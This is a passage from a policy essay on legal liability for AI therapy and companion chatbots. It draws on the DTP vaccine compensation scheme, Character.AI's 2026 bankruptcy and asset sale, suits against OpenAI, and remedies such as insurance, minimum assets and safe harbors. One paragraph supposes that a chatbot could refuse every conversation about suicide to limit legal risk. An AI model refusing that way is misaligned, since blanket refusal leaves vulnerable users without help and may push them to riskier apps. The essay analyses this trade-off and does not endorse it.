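In the early 1980s three companies supplied American children with the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents began to sue, saying the whooping cough component had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine product liability suits over DTP between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

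When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine, and health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses for older children. By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside $8 of that for liability.

The danger in this case was that children would miss the vaccine altogether, rather than get a worse one. Unvaccinated children faced a higher risk than vaccinated children, so withdrawal could raise harm even if nobody moved to another supplier.

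More care would not have protected the vaccine makers much, because many of the injuries probably had another cause. In 2006 researchers tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy and brain damage had been blamed on vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy. When courts make careful firms pay for harm they didn't cause, those firms may be able to protect themselves only by leaving the market.

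Congress created a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in November 1986. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured families must apply to it before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion since it opened in 1988. Lawsuits fell sharply, and a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects arrived in 1991. But the number of companies making vaccines for the US kept falling, so liability wasn't the only reason to leave.

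A similar scheme for therapy chatbots would reduce the pressure on careful developers to close, but it would also reduce every developer's incentive to be careful. That was tolerable for vaccines because the FDA licenses each one and inspects the factories. Therapy chatbots have no comparable oversight, and nobody has shown that they prevent more harm than they cause.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

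Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In a sworn statement, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, the company's struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about the lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating.

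Character.AI would probably have failed without the lawsuits. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even apart from its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figures. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and switching to cheaper chips and open-weight models.

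Even so, fear of litigation may have deterred investors from providing the new money that other unprofitable AI companies rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were able to raise new money despite spending far more than they earned. Investors would have the same fear about a careful start-up such as Yara if they couldn't tell it apart from a careless one.

Character.ai held a bankruptcy auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mostly to license some of the technology.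 The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed on November 13, less than three weeks before the auction, and that a judge made Character.AI reveal the new company's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s.

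People with unpaid injury claims can't expect much. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, and the company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first. Injured users then share whatever remains with the other unsecured creditors, unless the company had insurance that covers their claims. For example, if $20 million were left to pay $100 million in claims, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar.

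Claimants probably can't pursue the new owner either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice offering the assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Buyers pay more on those terms, which helps creditors, but the app can then keep running under an owner who may not be liable for earlier claims.

Families who sued early did better. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of their cases, without admitting liability or disclosing the terms (Fortune, 2026). Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and part of that money bought out the company's investors. That deal gave the families a second defendant that could certainly pay.

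The lawsuits did change the company's behavior while it was still solvent. It ended open-ended chat for minors after several families sued. But KQED reports that nearly a year later, its filings still showed at least two million children among its roughly 12 million monthly users.

### Where AI liability stands

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more cases over suicides and delusions followed that November. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts more than a dozen private suits. It also reports that eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. Kentucky brought the first state suit over chatbot harm to children in January 2026, against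 Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

A developer's liability depends partly on whether a chatbot is legally a product. Makers of defective products can be strictly liable, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on this in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. The parties settled, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026 (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to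 Protect Kids’ Data*), so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Lawmakers have started to answer some of these questions. California's companion chatbot law lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Another California law, also in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. In the European Union, a new directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026. It covers medically recognized psychological harm and makes it easier to prove a defect in very complex products.

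OpenAI can pay far larger damages than a small app can, so lawsuits should have more effect on general-purpose chatbots. This helps because most users of a closed therapy app probably switch to those chatbots. But people can sue over a bad answer much more easily than over a refusal to talk. A company could reduce its legal risk by cutting off every conversation about suicide and giving a hotline number, even if this increased total harm by driving users to more dangerous companion apps.

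### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to carry liability insurance, as most American states do with drivers. Victims of a small company would then get paid, but the company might not become more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

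The earlier example shows why. If the insurer can check for the precaution, it charges $10 million a year to companies that take it and $20 million to those that don't, so the small company saves $7 million overall by taking it. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge everyone the same. Then no company gains anything by taking the precaution, so they all skip it and the premium settles at $20 million.

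| Cost of care plus damages or premiums, $ million a year | Large and careful | Small and careful | Small and careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Compulsory insurance, priced by care | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Compulsory insurance, one price for all | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Minimum assets of $40 million | 13 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Safe harbor | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe harbor and insurance priced by care | 3 | 3 | 20 |

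Insurance priced by how careful a company is gives the careless company the strongest reason to leave the market. But it also raises a small careful company's costs from $5 million to $13 million, which could put it out of business. Some insurers may not offer cover at any price. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. If insurance were compulsory, refusals like these would effectively ban any company that couldn't get cover.

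Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can inspect their customers, set conditions, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurance has the most room to improve safety where catastrophes would hurt outsiders, and less where products hurt their buyers, who already give firms a reason to be careful.

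He therefore proposes a narrow insurance requirement for the few leading AI developers. A single specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Each buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

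Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research. His argument fits frontier developers well, because they are few enough that an insurer could afford to examine each one closely. His doubts about relying on insurance for product accidents seem too optimistic about chatbots, whose users often can't tell that a product is harming them. The better reason not to rely on insurance for companion apps is that inspecting an app that earns $100 a month would cost more than any premium its owner could pay.

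### Minimum assets

The law could instead require every supplier to hold a minimum level of assets, so that it has enough to lose if it is held liable. In the example, any minimum above $30 million would make the precaution worthwhile for the supplier, even though the possible loss is $100 million. Regulators would only have to check a company's accounts, not its safety work. Shavell (2005) considers a minimum asset requirement potentially better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a company is.

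But he warns that it may keep out firms that ought to operate. Even a very low minimum would have closed Yara, while Character.AI, which raised $150 million in 2023, would have met the requirement at first. A minimum protects large companies from competition whether or not they are careful. It makes more sense for developers of models that could cause a catastrophe, since few start-ups can afford to build those.

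### Liability for model suppliers and app stores

When an app maker can't pay all the damages, courts could make its supplier pay the rest. In the example, a model supplier that had to cover the other $80 million of a loss would expect to pay $16 million a year for a careless app and $8 million for a careful one. It would have a reason to demand the precaution, charge careless customers more or cut them off. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI's product, and the new European directive also covers component makers.

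App stores could play the same role, but US law often protects them from claims over what other people publish. Making the stores liable would affect far more apps than suing developers one at a time.

A supplier that can't easily tell careful customers from careless ones might drop them all. An app with a few thousand users pays a model supplier very little, so even a careful app may not be worth an expected $8 million in damages. Banning every therapy and companion app would be the simplest way to avoid the lawsuits. The careful app makers would probably close, while others could switch to open-weight models, whose publishers would be harder to hold responsible for how apps use them. Character.AI had already made that switch to save money. Suppliers would be less likely to ban all these apps if they were liable only when they failed to make reasonable checks.

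### A safe harbor

A safe harbor protects a firm from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. It works much like a negligence rule, except that the firm knows in advance what counts as reasonable care. In the example, it cuts the careful large company's costs from $13 million to $3 million, and the small company now does better if it takes the precaution too. Of these remedies, a safe harbor most reduces a careful firm's reason to leave.

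Utah gives developers of therapy chatbots a defense against the charge of practicing without a license if they adopt a written safety policy, involve licensed professionals, test the product and file the policy with the state. The defense doesn't protect a company from a family's lawsuit over a death, so it would have removed only part of the risk that worried Yara's founders.

A careful company in the example still has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and nobody would compensate the victims. A fund like the one for vaccines, financed by a small charge on each developer, could pay them.

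A safe harbor also needs a standard that careless firms can't easily meet. If a firm can qualify by writing down procedures, as members of Responsible Care did, a careless company gets the same protection and has even less reason to be careful. The standard would have to depend on how the chatbot performs in tests that the developer didn't choose, and the protection would have to lapse when a new version fails them. Developers who don't qualify should still have to carry insurance. In the example, a careful company of either size would then pay $3 million a year and a careless one $20 million.
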